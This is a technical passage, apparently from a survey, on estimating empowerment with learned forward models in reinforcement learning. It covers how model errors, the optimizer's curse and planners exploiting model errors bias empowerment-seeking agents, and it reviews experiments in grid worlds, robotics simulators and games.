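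Let $\omega(a\mid s)$ be the distribution that proposes actions and $q(a\mid s',s)$ the decoder's probability for each action. Mutual information is the average of $\log p(a\mid s',s)/\omega(a\mid s)$, where $p(a\mid s',s)$ is the correct probability of the action given both states. Multiplying and dividing by $q$ inside the logarithm splits it into two parts:

$$I(A;S'\mid s) = \mathbb{E}\!\left[\log\frac{q(a\mid s',s)}{\omega(a\mid s)}\right] + \mathbb{E}\!\left[D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(p(a\mid s',s)\,\|\,q(a\mid s',s)\big)\right]$$

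The last term is the average Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far the decoder's probabilities are from the correct ones. It is never negative, so the first term alone is a lower bound on the mutual information. The bound is exact when the decoder is perfect. Improving the decoder and the proposal distribution together raises the bound towards the capacity.

Both expectations run over actions drawn from $\omega$ and outcomes drawn from the dynamics. Mohamed and Rezende point out that the transition probability only weights the average and does not appear inside the logarithm. An agent can therefore estimate the bound from real transitions without knowing their probabilities. They also developed versions that use a model but found them less efficient.

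If the outcomes come from a forward model instead, every step of the derivation still holds, but for the model's dynamics:

$$\text{bound computed on imagined outcomes} \;\le\; C(\hat p)$$

This inequality does not involve the true empowerment, $C(p)$. In the three-state world, for example, the learned model includes an exit from state 3 that does not exist. A decoder trained on imagined transitions from that state learns to infer the action perfectly from the next state, so the bound is exactly 1 bit. This is a valid and tight lower bound on the model's capacity, but the true empowerment is zero.

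A weak decoder can partly offset such an error. If it recovers only half of the imaginary bit, the estimate is 0.5 bits, which is closer to the truth. Training the decoder longer would then make the estimate worse. *Separation-Utility Pareto Frontier* (2026) contrasts variational lower bounds, which can systematically underestimate dependence when the auxiliary model is poor, with plug-in estimates from counts, which tend to overestimate it. An empowerment agent that computes a variational bound inside a model fitted to scarce data is subject to both errors, and the larger one determines whether the estimate is too high or too low.

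Testing a forward model on real outcomes would penalise its errors. *Mutual Information Estimation via Triangular Transport Maps* (2026) analyses an estimator that fits one distribution for the outcome given the input and another for the outcome overall, then averages the log of their ratio over samples. For given fits, the estimate's expected error is the Kullback–Leibler error of the overall distribution minus that of the conditional one. A forward model is a conditional distribution of this kind, so errors in it lower the estimate. The penalty disappears when the agent draws its test outcomes from the forward model itself, because those outcomes follow the model's distribution exactly.

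### Learning empowerment inside a learned model

*Unsupervised Real-Time Control through Variational Empowerment* is the clearest example of a variational bound computed on imagined outcomes. Its forward model compresses sensor readings into a hidden state and predicts the mean and variance of the next hidden state. Training then repeats four steps:

1. The current policy acts inside the model for a fixed number of steps, which produces an imagined trajectory.
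2. At each state on the trajectory, the proposal distribution draws one action and the model draws one next state.
3. The decoder gives a probability for that action. The log of this probability, minus the log of the action's probability under the proposal distribution, is the estimate of empowerment at that state.
4. The algorithm adds up the estimates and follows their gradient to improve the decoder, the proposal distribution and the policy. The gradient for the policy passes back through the model's own transitions.

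During training, the real environment supplies only the data used to train the model. When the finished policy runs in the real environment, another network uses each new observation to keep the hidden state from drifting away from the environment's actual state. The imagined trajectories in step 1 are not corrected in this way.

The method sums one-step empowerment along a trajectory instead of computing the capacity of long action sequences, so no single estimate requires feeding the model's predictions back into it. In a box with one ball, the ball spent its time in very similar places whether training used this sum or 10-step empowerment.

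The paper lists a high-quality model among its key assumptions. The pendulum experiment met this assumption because it used the known equations of motion. The other experiments used learned models of one ball in a box, four balls that sense one another with 40 laser measurements each, and a two-legged robot with 24 sensor readings.

### What a single network predicts away from its data

An ordinary neural network, unlike a Gaussian process, has no prior to return to far from its training data. It may output a variance, but it learns this from the scatter in its training data, so the variance describes transition noise in the regions that data covers. In a region without data, training constrains neither the mean nor the variance.

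How the network extrapolates beyond its data depends partly on the units it is built from. Latent-GCE produces its matrix with rectified linear units, which output zero for negative inputs and leave positive inputs unchanged. Far enough in any direction, the output of a network of these units becomes linear, so the trend it has there continues indefinitely. Suppose the fitted gain is $1+0.1x$ at position $x$, because the agent's commands had slightly more effect at one end of the region it explored. With a power of 1 and a noise variance of 0.1, computed empowerment is 1.73 bits at $x=0$, 2.68 at $x=10$ and 4.98 at $x=90$. If the real gain levels off at 1, true empowerment is 1.73 bits everywhere, and computed empowerment is highest in the least explored places.

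The learned model in the one-ball experiment has a hidden layer of sigmoid units, whose outputs level off near 0 or 1 for large inputs. Far enough from the data, nearly all the units have levelled off, so changing the action no longer changes the prediction. Computed empowerment then falls towards zero, much as it does with a Gaussian process. But the distance at which this happens depends on the network's weights and has no particular connection to where the data end. Between the edge of the data and that distance, there can be a wide region where the network's predictions are wrong but have high confidence.

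Either behaviour can be correct. If a robot's motors work the same way in every room, it is right to assume the same gain in an unexplored room, and the Gaussian process's caution is mistaken. A single network's output doesn't show whether that assumption holds, but an ensemble provides some warning because its members can disagree where data are missing.

### Errors that grow over a rollout

Errors in a rollout (a chain of one-step predictions) can grow because the model multiplies them at every step, or because a small error moves the predicted state into a region where the model has less data and predicts less accurately.

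Small one-step errors can add up to a large overestimate of control. Suppose a door has jammed for good, but the model gives each push a 5% chance of opening it and predicts that it then stays open. Some error of this kind is normal, because a network with the usual softmax output never gives a probability of exactly zero. The predicted probability that the door is open is 0.05 after one push, 0.40 after ten and 0.92 after fifty. Waiting always leaves the door shut, so as the number of pushes grows, the model increasingly overstates how much the choice between pushing and waiting affects the door.

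The table compares this with a system in which each step multiplies the state by a constant and adds the agent's command. The true multiplier is 1. The total power of the commands is at most 1, and noise of variance 1 enters only at the end.

| Situation | 1 step (bits) | 10 steps (bits) | 50 steps (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jammed door, true value | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Jammed door, model with 5% error | 0.03 | 0.25 | 0.80 |
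| Multiplier 1, true value | 0.50 | 1.73 | 2.84 |
| Model with multiplier 1.1 | 0.50 | 2.41 | 8.00 |
| Model with multiplier 0.9 | 0.50 | 1.25 | 1.32 |

In each case the one-step estimate is nearly or exactly right, so a test of one-step empowerment would have revealed almost none of the error. The multiplier rows also show that compounding can lower the estimate, because the effects of the agent's early commands fade too quickly in a model that makes the world slightly too stable.

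The multiplier figures depend on the noise entering only at the end. If noise of variance 1 enters at every step, the model amplifies it along with the commands, so every entry in those three rows becomes 0.5 bits and the error in the multiplier has no effect. The error still affects methods that add a fixed amount of noise to the final state.

Latent-GCE estimates empowerment without rollouts by directly predicting where a command sequence ends. Errors therefore don't compound from step to step, but the regression has more inputs to fit. In the linear example, looking ahead ten steps with ten commands at each step means 100 inputs instead of ten. Keeping the largest false singular value at 0.63 would then take about 430 samples instead of 100.

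### What the papers measured

There is little direct evidence of how accurate these models are. *Unsupervised Real-Time Control through Variational Empowerment* describes the resulting behaviour but gives no prediction errors for its learned models. The ball moves to the middle of its box, the four balls keep away from the walls, and the robot balances. These sensible outcomes suggest that the models got the broad pattern of control right, such as a ball having less influence when it is against a wall. But the behaviour would look the same if the models overstated empowerment by a similar amount everywhere.

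*Efficient Empowerment Estimation for Unsupervised Stabilization* tests its model's predictions on a pendulum that the agent sees only as images. The paper compares the predicted final image with the real one when the pendulum starts upright and is pushed one way, pushed the other way or not pushed. The images match in all three cases. This is encouraging because the upright state matters most, but the test covers only one starting state, and the agent visits that state often once it has learned to balance.

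The same paper compares maps of empowerment for the pendulum with an analytical solution, which is itself a linear approximation over three steps. The shapes agree well, but the maps were normalised, so a uniform overestimate would not have appeared. The average estimate also varied less over ten training runs than it did with rival methods, though all ten runs could still share a bias.

Sampling bias was probably small on the pendulum, because the system has only two state variables and one motor, and the estimate settled after about 200,000 steps. The paper's hardest test is a simulated one-legged hopper with a lookahead of 64 steps, where the regression has far more to fit. The hopper learned to stay standing, whereas it fell over under a random policy. However, the paper has no reference value to compare with the hopper's estimated empowerment.

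Mohamed and Rezende provide the only comparison with exact values. They computed empowerment by Blahut–Arimoto in small grid worlds of at most 400 states and compared it with their variational estimate, which came from real transitions and images of the grid. In a world with two rooms, the correlation was 1.00 and the $R^2$ was 0.90. The high correlation and lower $R^2$ suggest that the estimates ranked the states correctly but were off in level or scale. The test used no learned forward model, so it evaluates the bound and the decoder but doesn't show how much error a model would add.

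## How maximising empowerment selects for model errors

The biases described so far push empowerment estimates up or down on average. Choosing between states adds a separate error, because an agent that goes wherever its estimate is highest tends to pick states it has overestimated, even if its errors average zero across all states.

### The optimizer's curse

*The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) named this effect in decision analysis. If someone makes unbiased estimates of the value of several options and picks the one with the highest estimate, that option will on average be worth less than its estimate. The highest estimate is usually high partly because the option is good and partly because its error is positive.

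Suppose an agent compares 100 states, each with a true empowerment of 2 nats. Its estimates have independent, normally distributed errors with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 0.3 nats. Each estimate is unbiased, but the largest of 100 draws from a normal distribution is on average 2.5 standard deviations above the mean, so the highest estimate is about 2.75 nats, or 0.75 nats too high. If the agent chooses that state, it expects about 16 effective outcomes when there are only about 7.

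| States compared | Average error of the winning score (nats) |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0 |
| 5 | 0.35 |
| 10 | 0.46 |
| 100 | 0.75 |
| 1,000 | 0.97 |
| 1,000,000 | 1.46 |

The agent loses nothing by its choice in this example because all the states are equally good, but it does lose empowerment when it knows some states better than others. Suppose it knows that one state has exactly 2.0 nats, and it can also choose from 100 less familiar states, each with a true value of 1.5 nats and the same error as before. At least one of the unfamiliar states will score above 2.0 about 99% of the time. The agent then goes to an unfamiliar state and loses half a nat.

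The overestimate shrinks when the true values are further apart. Smith and Winkler simulated a choice between three options with evenly spaced values, and their *Correction to: "The Optimizer's Curse"* (2007) gives larger overestimates than the original paper. Scaled to errors of 0.3 nats, the corrected figures imply that an agent choosing between three states whose empowerment differs in steps of 0.3 nats picks the best one 73% of the time and overestimates the empowerment of its choice by 0.16 nats. With steps of 0.9 nats, it picks the best one 98% of the time and overestimates by 0.02 nats.

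The highest estimate can be too high even when the estimates are too low on average. If the 100 estimates are 0.5 nats too low on average, as they might be under an averaged model, the highest is still 0.25 nats too high.

Errors that many states share do less harm, because they move those states' scores together and so can't affect the choice among them. Neighbouring states often share errors, since the agent estimates them from the same data. If half of the error variance is common to all 100 states, the winning score is 0.53 nats too high instead of 0.75.

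Rare, large errors do more harm than their average suggests. Suppose the estimate is exact in 99% of states and 1 nat too high in the rest, perhaps because the model includes a few exits that don't exist. The average error is only 0.01 nats. But if the agent picks the highest estimate among 100 equally empowered states, there is a 63% chance that at least one is overestimated, so the estimate it picks is 0.63 nats too high on average. A test on randomly chosen states could easily miss errors that the agent finds when it searches for the highest estimate.

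### From choosing a state to searching a model

Before each move, Jung and colleagues' pendulum agent compares only five candidate states, which limits how much it can select for errors. In a newer method, described in *Flexible Empowerment at Reasoning with Extended Best-of-N Sampling*, a policy proposes a fixed number of actions and the agent uses learned models to give each an empowerment-based score. A separate parameter sets how strongly the agent favours the highest-scoring actions. The paper acknowledges that modelling errors may lead the agent to favour states where its actions increase uncertainty.

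In the paper's experiments, greedier selection lowered returns on a pole-balancing task and raised them on a task of moving a point mass to a goal. The paper attributes this difference to exploration helping only in the second task. Selection for model errors might also have contributed to the low pole-balancing returns, but the paper doesn't compare its scores with true empowerment, so its results can't separate the two effects.

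An agent that plans inside its model searches far more candidates. With a choice of five torques at each of ten moves, there are about 9.8 million action sequences. Training a policy inside a model searches a continuous range of policies by repeatedly changing the policy in whatever direction raises the predicted score. This finds errors more efficiently than random draws, because a small overestimate can lead the search towards a larger one nearby.

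The search also takes the agent away from its model's training data. *Closing the Train-Test Gap in World Models for Gradient-Based Planning* (2025) describes how planners that optimise actions through a learned model propose action sequences unlike those in the training data. These sequences lead to states that were rare or absent in training, where the model's predictions have large errors.

Empowerment adds another search inside this one. To score a single state, the agent looks for the action distribution that carries the most information under the model, which already favours actions whose outcomes the model wrongly predicts to be distinctive. It then looks for a route to the state with the highest score. A model error can therefore make a state look empowered, reachable, or both. *RENEW* (Bhamidipaty, Kochenderfer and Ramamoorthy, 2026) illustrates the second kind of error with a maze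 in which an imagined route passes through a wall and reaches the goal in three steps instead of seven. For an empowerment maximiser, the same false gap would also increase the number of cells it appears able to reach.

### Model exploitation in reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning researchers call this failure "model exploitation". A policy scores well under the learned model because of the model's errors, then does badly in the real environment. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) traces the idea to control theory in the 1990s. By 2018, researchers were describing policies that exploited regions where a learned model had little data, and the term "model exploitation" spread over the following year.

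The same paper shows how hard the problem is to rule out. It defines a model as exploitable if one policy has a higher value than another under the model but a lower value under the real dynamics. It proves that, for finite sets of states and actions, a model is exploitable if its ranking of policies differs in any way from the ranking under the real dynamics, unless all policies have equal value under one of the two. This holds even among policies that are close to optimal. The intuition is that unless predicted and real value increase in exactly the same directions, some small change to a policy raises its predicted value and lowers its real value.

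The theorem covers any two value functions over the same states and actions. It should therefore apply to an empowerment maximiser, whose reward and transitions both come from the model. But it doesn't show that the reversals are large, or that an optimiser will reach one.

A second theorem limits their size by limiting how far ahead the agent looks. For rewards between 0 and 1, let $\delta$ be the largest error in the model's transition probabilities, measured by total variation distance (the most by which the model can misjudge the probability of any set of next states). Let $\varepsilon$ be the largest reversal one is willing to tolerate. No reversal can exceed $\varepsilon$ on both sides if the effective horizon is at most

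$$H = \frac{(1+\varepsilon)+\sqrt{(1-\varepsilon)^2+4\varepsilon/\delta}}{2}$$

With a tolerance of 1, which is the most an agent can earn in one step, an error of 1% allows a horizon of 11 steps. An error of 0.01% allows 101 steps, so a model a hundred times as accurate lets the agent plan only about nine times as far. The formula assumes that the model and reality have the same reward function. An empowerment maximiser violates this assumption, so the guarantee doesn't apply to it.

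Tian, Wen and Li (2026), in *A Plan or an Adversarial Example?*, measured what happens as a planner searches for longer. They used published forward models that predict features of camera images, and a standard planner called the cross-entropy method. The planner samples 300 action sequences, keeps the 30 whose predicted outcomes are closest to the goal, samples new sequences similar to those, and repeats. Tian and colleagues executed the planner's current plan in the simulator after every round. In a task with two rooms joined by a door, the share of plans that reached the goal peaked early:

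| Rounds of search | Plans that reach the goal |
|---|---|
| 11 | 56% |
| 30 | 39% |
| 60 | 28% |

Over the standard 30 rounds, the predicted distance to the goal kept falling while the real distance began to rise. Among candidates within round 10, on average 85% of a predicted difference between two candidates carried over to their real results. By round 20 only 44% did, so the planner was selecting mostly on model error. This effect, known as the optimizer's curse, got stronger as the search continued.

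Tian and colleagues tested 13 combinations of model, task and planner. In seven of them, the final plan failed on 14% to 68% of the problems that an earlier plan had solved. In the other six, it failed on 8% or less.

In the two-room task, they also traced the failures to the training data, where the recorded positions showed the agent moving half as far per action as it did in the images. The model learned both rates, but its error on held-out data looked normal, so the ordinary test of predictive accuracy did not reveal this systematic error. Fine-tuning on corrected positions cut the share of lost problems from 52% to 5%.

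Training a policy inside a model can have the same result. *PlayWorld* (2026) fine-tuned robot policies inside models that generate video of what the robot's actions would do. A model trained on human demonstrations often predicted success where the real robot would fail. Policies learned to exploit these errors, and their real success rates fell. With a model trained on the robot's own undirected play, which included missed grasps and collisions, real success rates were up to 65% higher after fine-tuning.

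*WoVR* (Jiang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) also found that a policy can gain from training inside an imperfect model. On a set of simulated manipulation tasks, a policy that started from a single demonstration trajectory succeeded 40.5% of the time. An earlier method that treats the learned model as an ordinary simulator raised this to 50.9%, with no gain on the longest tasks. *WoVR* raised it to 69.5%, partly by starting imagined rollouts close to critical moments, so that errors had less time to build up, and by updating the model with data from the improved policy. It also used a more accurate video model, so the policy's exploitation of model errors doesn't explain the whole difference between the two methods.

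There is some evidence on the other side. *Dream-MPC* (2026) found only a small gap between predicted and actual returns on a two-link pendulum swing-up task, over three training runs with ten test episodes each. The paper suggests that a short horizon and replanning at every step limited the errors. Replanning also helped in the two-room task. Tian and colleagues' standard planner solved 88% of problems there when it stopped each search after 10 rounds and could make a second plan.

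*The Edge-of-Reach Problem in Offline Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2024) found that methods which learn from a fixed dataset can fail even when their imagined rollouts use the true dynamics. The rollouts stop after a set number of steps, and the agent never tries any actions from some of the states where they end, so it cannot correct overestimates of those states' values. An empowerment maximiser that learns long-run values from short rollouts could fail for the same reason, even with a perfect forward model.

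### Empowerment maximisers in larger environments

The closest evidence for empowerment itself comes from *Scaling Empowered Agents*, published in October 2026. It introduces SEE (Skills Estimate Empowerment), a method that doesn't use a forward model. One policy learns a range of skills, which are closed-loop behaviours each labelled by a vector. A classifier predicts which skill the agent used from the starting state and a later state. If its predictions are reliable, the agent has many distinguishable options from that starting state. A second policy learns to reach states where estimated empowerment is high.

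The paper tests SEE in four settings. Its evaluation includes measures that don't depend on the estimated mutual information, because high mutual information doesn't guarantee meaningful behaviour.

| Environment | Variables that count towards empowerment | Independent measure |
|---|---|---|
| Ant: a four-legged robot in a walled arena with a ball | All 42 state variables | Distance to the centre |
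| AntSoccer: the same robot, arena and ball | The ball's position | Distance to the ball |
| BuilderBench: a gripper and three cubes | The cubes' positions | Distance to the cubes |
| Craftax-Classic: a survival and crafting game | The agent's inventory | Achievements unlocked |

In the first three settings, the paper compares SEE with Latent-GCE, which fits a linear-Gaussian channel to the dynamics, and with Mohamed and Rezende's variational method. It uses five training runs for SEE and Latent-GCE and three for the variational method, and averages each evaluation over 128 randomised environments. SEE learned to go to the centre of the arena, to the ball and to the cubes. In the crafting game it unlocked 7 to 8 of 22 achievements, compared with about 5.5 for the best earlier exploration method trained without external reward.

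Both baselines did much worse. In Ant, the Latent-GCE agent stayed nearly still. In AntSoccer, it didn't reliably reach the ball, and when it did, it sometimes kicked the ball into a corner, where the walls limit the ball's movement and empowerment over the ball's position should be low. The variational method was unstable, with very large estimates at the start of training, and its agent hardly moved in either task.

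The agent may kick the ball into a corner because its model overstates control there, but the paper doesn't compare the model's estimate with the true value. There are other explanations, the simplest being poor data coverage. Latent-GCE depends on data from highly empowered regions, and an agent that barely moves doesn't collect any. SEE, by contrast, visited almost the whole arena during training. Poor coverage could produce errors for the agent to exploit, or it could leave the agent with no useful signal to follow. The motionless agent in Ant looks more like the second case.

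The comparison may also disadvantage the baselines. Neither has complete public code, so the SEE researchers wrote their own versions, adapting Latent-GCE from a partial codebase. These versions did reproduce earlier results on a pendulum and a ball in a box. The baselines also estimate a different quantity. SEE measures closed-loop empowerment, where the agent can react to what happens, while Latent-GCE considers sequences of 100 actions fixed in advance and the variational method considers sequences of 30. A legged robot that can't react may have little control anywhere, so the centre of the arena might be worth less to it.

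### High scores from tiny movements

A variant of SEE gives clearer evidence that an agent can score highly without behaving usefully. The standard version for continuous tasks trains its classifier on pairs of states from anywhere along a trajectory. The variant trains only on skills that begin at the state in question, which follows the definition of empowerment more closely. In Ant, the variant's mutual information rose to high values although the agent did nothing meaningful. The paper attributes this to the classifier and the skills overfitting to small perturbations of the robot's state.

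A second variant had a more flexible classifier. In Ant, its estimates were higher than the standard version's, but its agent explored less and ended up further from the centre. In AntSoccer, the ball reached 280 of the arena's 576 cells during training, compared with 539 with the standard version. Each variant had three training runs.

These agents exploited a learned classifier, not a forward model. The skills ran in the real simulator, so every transition was genuine, and any error would have been in how well the classifier recognised a skill from its results. The variants show that optimising a learned estimate of empowerment can raise the estimate without producing useful control, but they provide no evidence about errors in predicted dynamics.

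The high values may not even have been wrong. In a continuous world with little noise, tiny movements can carry a lot of information. In *The Geometry of Empowerment*, Ji, Levine and colleagues (2026) prove that a state in such a world can have unlimited empowerment while giving the agent almost no ability to adapt to a new task. An agent that finds such a state may have maximised its true empowerment.

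SEE limits this by adding noise to its classifier's input states, with a standard deviation of 0.05 in Ant. But a classifier can combine evidence from many variables, so a shift of 0.05 in each of 42 variables is as easy to detect as a shift of 0.32 in one. This may help explain why the variant that failed in Ant worked in AntSoccer, where only the ball's two coordinates counted. Testing the classifier on new rollouts would show whether it had overfitted or found real but trivial differences.

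The estimate can also be misleadingly low. In the crafting game, the standard classifier's estimates collapsed even though its agent unlocked many achievements. The variant that had failed in Ant performed best in this game.

### Computed against true empowerment

There is a strong argument that maximising empowerment selects for model errors, and Tian and colleagues measured such selection directly in planners with goals. No published study appears to have measured the size of the effect for empowerment, or to have compared computed with true empowerment along the path of an agent that maximises the computed value.

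*Scaling Empowered Agents* tracks its estimates alongside the independent measures during training, but has no true values to compare them with in its main environments. Mohamed and Rezende compared their estimates with exact values in grid worlds, but without a forward model that an agent could exploit. *Estimating the Empowerment of Language Model Agents* (2025) checks its estimator against a value calculated directly from a forward model. That model is built by counting transitions in recorded trajectories, so the reference value is also a plug-in estimate and can overstate control where data are scarce. The reference value also measures the information carried by the actions the agents took, which can be well below the channel capacity.

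## How agents that learn while they act treat unexplored states

When an agent visits a state because it overestimated its empowerment there, it collects data that can correct its model. If it underestimates its empowerment in a state, it stays away and gets no such data. Learning from its own actions therefore corrects overestimates more reliably than underestimates.

### Which errors the agent's own visits correct

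In the earlier example, 100 states are all worth 2 nats, and the errors in the agent's estimates have a standard deviation of 0.3 nats. If one visit reveals a state's true value, the agent goes to the state with the highest estimate, finds that it is worth 2 nats, and moves on to the next highest. It stops when no unvisited state has an estimate above 2 nats. By then it has visited about half the states and corrected every overestimate. Its estimates for the other half are still too low, by 0.24 nats on average.

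This does no harm if the states are equally good. But if one of them has a true empowerment of 2.3 nats, there is a 16% chance that its estimate is below 2 and the agent never finds it. If ignorance also lowers the estimate of every unvisited state by 0.5 nats, as averaging over possible dynamics might, that chance rises to 75%.

Overestimates can also persist, because an empowerment maximiser is rewarded for being in a state, not for using the options there. The agent in the enclosed maze cell, for example, computes an empowerment of 0.96 bits only because of steps it has never tried. If it rates the other cells lower, it can stay there indefinitely without testing those steps. A correction can also come too late. An agent that enters state 3 of the three-state world because its model includes an exit that doesn't exist will soon discover the mistake, but it can't leave.

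In *Measuring Empowerment from Offline Data for Intrinsically Motivated Exploration*, Garg, Myers and colleagues (2026) point out that methods which learn online can fix errors in their learned models with fresh data, but methods that learn from a fixed dataset cannot. They adapted four existing estimators to fixed datasets and mapped the results for a four-legged robot in a maze and in an arena with a ball. One estimator reached its maximum possible value almost everywhere, and another gave practically unbounded values. A third also failed, and the fourth was noisy and captured only the coarse pattern.

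The lack of fresh data is one possible cause. Another is that the estimator with the unlimited values uses a bound known for its high variance. Garg and colleagues' own method keeps its policy close to the actions in the dataset and gives more plausible maps, with peaks at the maze's junctions and around the ball. They judged these maps by eye because they couldn't compute the true values.

### An empowerment maximiser among lava and ice

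Mantiuk, Zhou and Wu (2025), in *From Curiosity to Competence*, tested an agent that has to learn its model while it follows empowerment. Their grid world has walls, lava that ends the episode, and ice on which the agent slips at random. The agent starts in a corner room and can leave only through a gap between walls and lava. It can reach the larger area beyond by a shortcut over the ice or by a longer, reliable route.

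The first of their two agents is tabular. Its state consists of its position and the direction it faces, and it can turn left, turn right or move forward. It learns its forward model by counting, starting from a uniform prior:

$$\hat p(s'\mid s,a)=\frac{\alpha\,n(s,a,s')+1}{\alpha\sum_{s''}n(s,a,s'')+|S|},\qquad \alpha=100\,|S|$$

Here $|S|$ is the number of states. (The printed formula omits $\alpha$ from the denominator, but the probabilities add up to one only if it is included.) The large value of $\alpha$ makes the agent learn fast. Before it tries an action, it assigns equal probability to every state in the grid as the result. After one trial, it assigns a probability of 99% to the result it observed.

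The agent computes one-step empowerment from this table with the Blahut–Arimoto algorithm and plans a route that collects as much empowerment as possible. Mantiuk and colleagues compared this empowerment reward with rewards for novelty, for information gain (how much a transition is expected to improve the model) and for combinations of information gain and empowerment. They ran each agent five times, for 10,000 steps each time.

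The agent that sought only empowerment stayed at its starting point and never died. The one that sought only information gain explored the most, but it often slipped into the lava while trying to learn to predict the ice. The agent that sought the sum of the two rewards explored most of the grid and discovered more states per death.

The second agent uses Dreamer, a reinforcement-learning system that learns a compressed description of the world from images and trains its policy on imagined trajectories. Computing the best action distribution took too much computation, so Mantiuk and colleagues used the mutual information under random actions as the empowerment reward. Over a million steps, this agent explored the whole first room but never got through the gap. Adding information gain helped again, though less clearly than for the tabular agent.

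### Why the agent stayed where it was

The agent's ignorance alone could explain the tabular result. The agent computes zero empowerment for every state where it has tried no actions, as in the room with the untried buttons. In the starting state, computed empowerment rises to more than 0.9 bits as soon as the agent has tried one action, and to about 1.57 bits once it has tried all three. From then on, unexplored states look much worse to the agent than the starting state.

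But the agent would also have had no reason to leave if it had known the whole grid. In an ordinary floor cell, its three actions always have three different results. The turns change its direction in opposite ways, and moving forward either changes its position or, against a wall, leaves everything as it was. True one-step empowerment is therefore $\log_2 3$, or 1.58 bits, in every such cell, whether in a corner or in the middle of a room. This is also the maximum for an agent with three actions, so even an optimistic agent, which assumed the best about every unexplored state, would not expect higher empowerment elsewhere.

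Either explanation alone could account for the tabular agent's behaviour, and the experiment can't distinguish between them. Adding information gain doesn't help, since it both compensates for the low estimates and gives the agent a reason to leave. A run with the true transition table and a longer lookahead would be more informative. Over five steps, for example, an agent can reach more places from open ground than from a corner, so an agent that knew the grid should leave the corner. If an agent stayed, it would be because it didn't know the grid.

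The Dreamer results fit the second explanation somewhat better. In further tests in simpler grids without randomness, the empowerment agent settled either far from walls and lava or near its starting point, which Mantiuk and colleagues call a "comfort zone". Ignorance might explain why an agent stays near its start, but not why it would prefer open ground. In grids where walls or balls moved at random, the same kind of agent kept moving, apparently because standing still no longer preserved its control.

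*A survey on intrinsic motivation in reinforcement learning* (2019) notes that in a static environment an empowerment maximiser stops moving once it finds the best state. Salge and colleagues wrote in 2013 that empowerment is not designed for exploration, and that an agent with high empowerment has no reason to change anything, even if it knows little about its environment. They also explained why the pendulum is easier than a maze. In a maze the agent can hold any position by doing nothing, so it climbs to the nearest local peak in empowerment and stays there. A moving pendulum can't hold its position, so its motion carries it through states of lower empowerment to better ones. This may have helped Jung and colleagues' agent learn, in addition to its optimism correction.

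Garg and colleagues warn that an agent rewarded with the empowerment of each state it visits may stay in a high-empowerment state instead of exploring. Suppose the agent's current state has an empowerment of 3 nats and the surrounding states have 1 nat each. Over the next three steps, it receives a total reward of 9 nats if it stays and 3 if it leaves. To encourage exploration, their method rewards each action with the highest empowerment reached in the trajectory, before or after that action. The agent then receives 3 nats per action whether it stays or leaves, so it can explore from the high-empowerment state without losing reward.

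They added this bonus to agents learning to reach goals in four simulated environments, with five training runs each. It sped up learning or raised success rates on five of nine combinations of task and dataset, and made little difference on the others. The main comparison is with agents that had no empowerment bonus, so it shows that the new bonus can help, but not how much better it is than the ordinary empowerment reward.

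### Empowerment added to a task reward

Massari, Biehl and colleagues got a more favourable result in similar grid worlds (*Experimental Evidence that Empowerment May Drive Exploration in Sparse-Reward Environments*, 2021). Their agent has two predictors of the next observation, one given only the current observation and the other also given the action. The intrinsic reward is the first predictor's error minus the second's, so it is highest where knowing the action most improves the prediction. Under several assumptions, increasing this reward also increases the mutual information between action and next observation, which is a lower bound on empowerment.

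They added it to a task reward that the agent received only when it reached a goal. The table gives the average number of time steps, over ten runs, before an agent reliably solved each task. A run that never succeeded counted as 10 million steps.

| Task | Task reward only | With curiosity reward | With empowerment-inspired reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cross three rooms with unlocked doors | 6,700,000 | 330,000 | 670,000 |
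| Find a key and unlock a door | 2,800,000 | 1,200,000 | 2,700,000 |
| Find a key behind one door to open another | 250,000 | 280,000 | 210,000 |

The empowerment-inspired reward cut the time for the first task by 90%. It made no significant difference to the second, and its advantage in the third was small (p = 0.041). Massari and colleagues call the results preliminary and say more research is needed to establish whether maximising empowerment consistently leads to exploration.

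This doesn't contradict Mantiuk and colleagues' finding, because the two experiments used empowerment differently. Mantiuk and colleagues' tabular agent had no goal besides empowerment and always took the action it rated highest. Massari and colleagues' agent also had a task reward, and its learning algorithm picks actions partly at random, so it could enter new rooms without the empowerment term. That term had a small weight, which they tuned for each task. It may also have rewarded useful steps directly, since opening a door changes what the agent sees in a way that depends on its action.

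A much larger comparison, *Building World Models from Intrinsic Motivation* (Keller, Kutscher and colleagues, 2026), suggests that curiosity is usually the better guide when the aim is to learn a model. Keller and colleagues tested 24 intrinsic rewards in Dreamer agents and measured how well the resulting models supported new tasks. They sorted the rewards into curiosity, entropy (visiting rarely seen states) and competency, which includes empowerment and skill learning. Curiosity did best overall. Many competency methods beat random exploration when the agent could sense its own joints, but gave no benefit when the agent learned from images in Craftax, the survival and crafting game. Keller and colleagues suspect this is because mutual information is hard to estimate from images, which would be a problem with the estimator rather than with empowerment as a goal. The skill-learning method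 SEE did well in the same game.

### What watching the first result is worth

The methods described so far add another reward to offset the agent's ignorance. An agent could instead include what it expects to learn in the empowerment calculation. In the two-button room, the averaged model gives zero empowerment for a single press. Letting the agent press twice shows how this alternative works.

In a variant of the door example, two lights replace the doors. Each of the two buttons always turns on its own light, but the agent doesn't know which, and it considers the two possible wirings equally likely. The agent presses twice, and only the final light counts as the outcome. If it chooses both presses in advance, the final light is equally likely to be the left or the right one under each of the four possible sequences, so the computed empowerment is 0 bits.

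If the second press can depend on the first result, the agent can press button 1, see which light comes on, and learn the wiring. It can then choose to end on the left light or the right one. These two policies lead to two different, certain outcomes, so its empowerment is 1 bit. Before the first press, the agent knows it can get the light it wants, even though it doesn't yet know which button it will press second.

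Only the final light counts. If both lights counted, even fixed sequences would give 1 bit, because an observer could see whether the agent had pressed the same button twice.

The same calculation separates ignorance from transition noise, which a one-step capacity can't do:

| What the agent believes about the lights | Presses fixed in advance (bits) | Second press may depend on first light (bits) |
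|---|---|---|
| Fixed wiring, even odds | 0 | 1 |
| Fixed wiring, 90% confidence | 0.53 | 1 |
| Known wiring, but the wrong light comes on 10% of the time | 0.53 | 0.53 |
| Fixed wiring at even odds, and the wrong light comes on 10% of the time | 0 | 0.32 |
| A random light at every press | 0 | 0 |

The second and third rows have the same one-step probabilities, so they give the same figure for presses chosen in advance. The figures differ once the agent can react, because it can learn the wiring by watching a light but can't predict the next random fault. When the wiring is fixed and there are no faults, reacting raises the figure by the agent's initial uncertainty about the wiring, which is 1 bit at even odds and 0.47 bits at 90% confidence.

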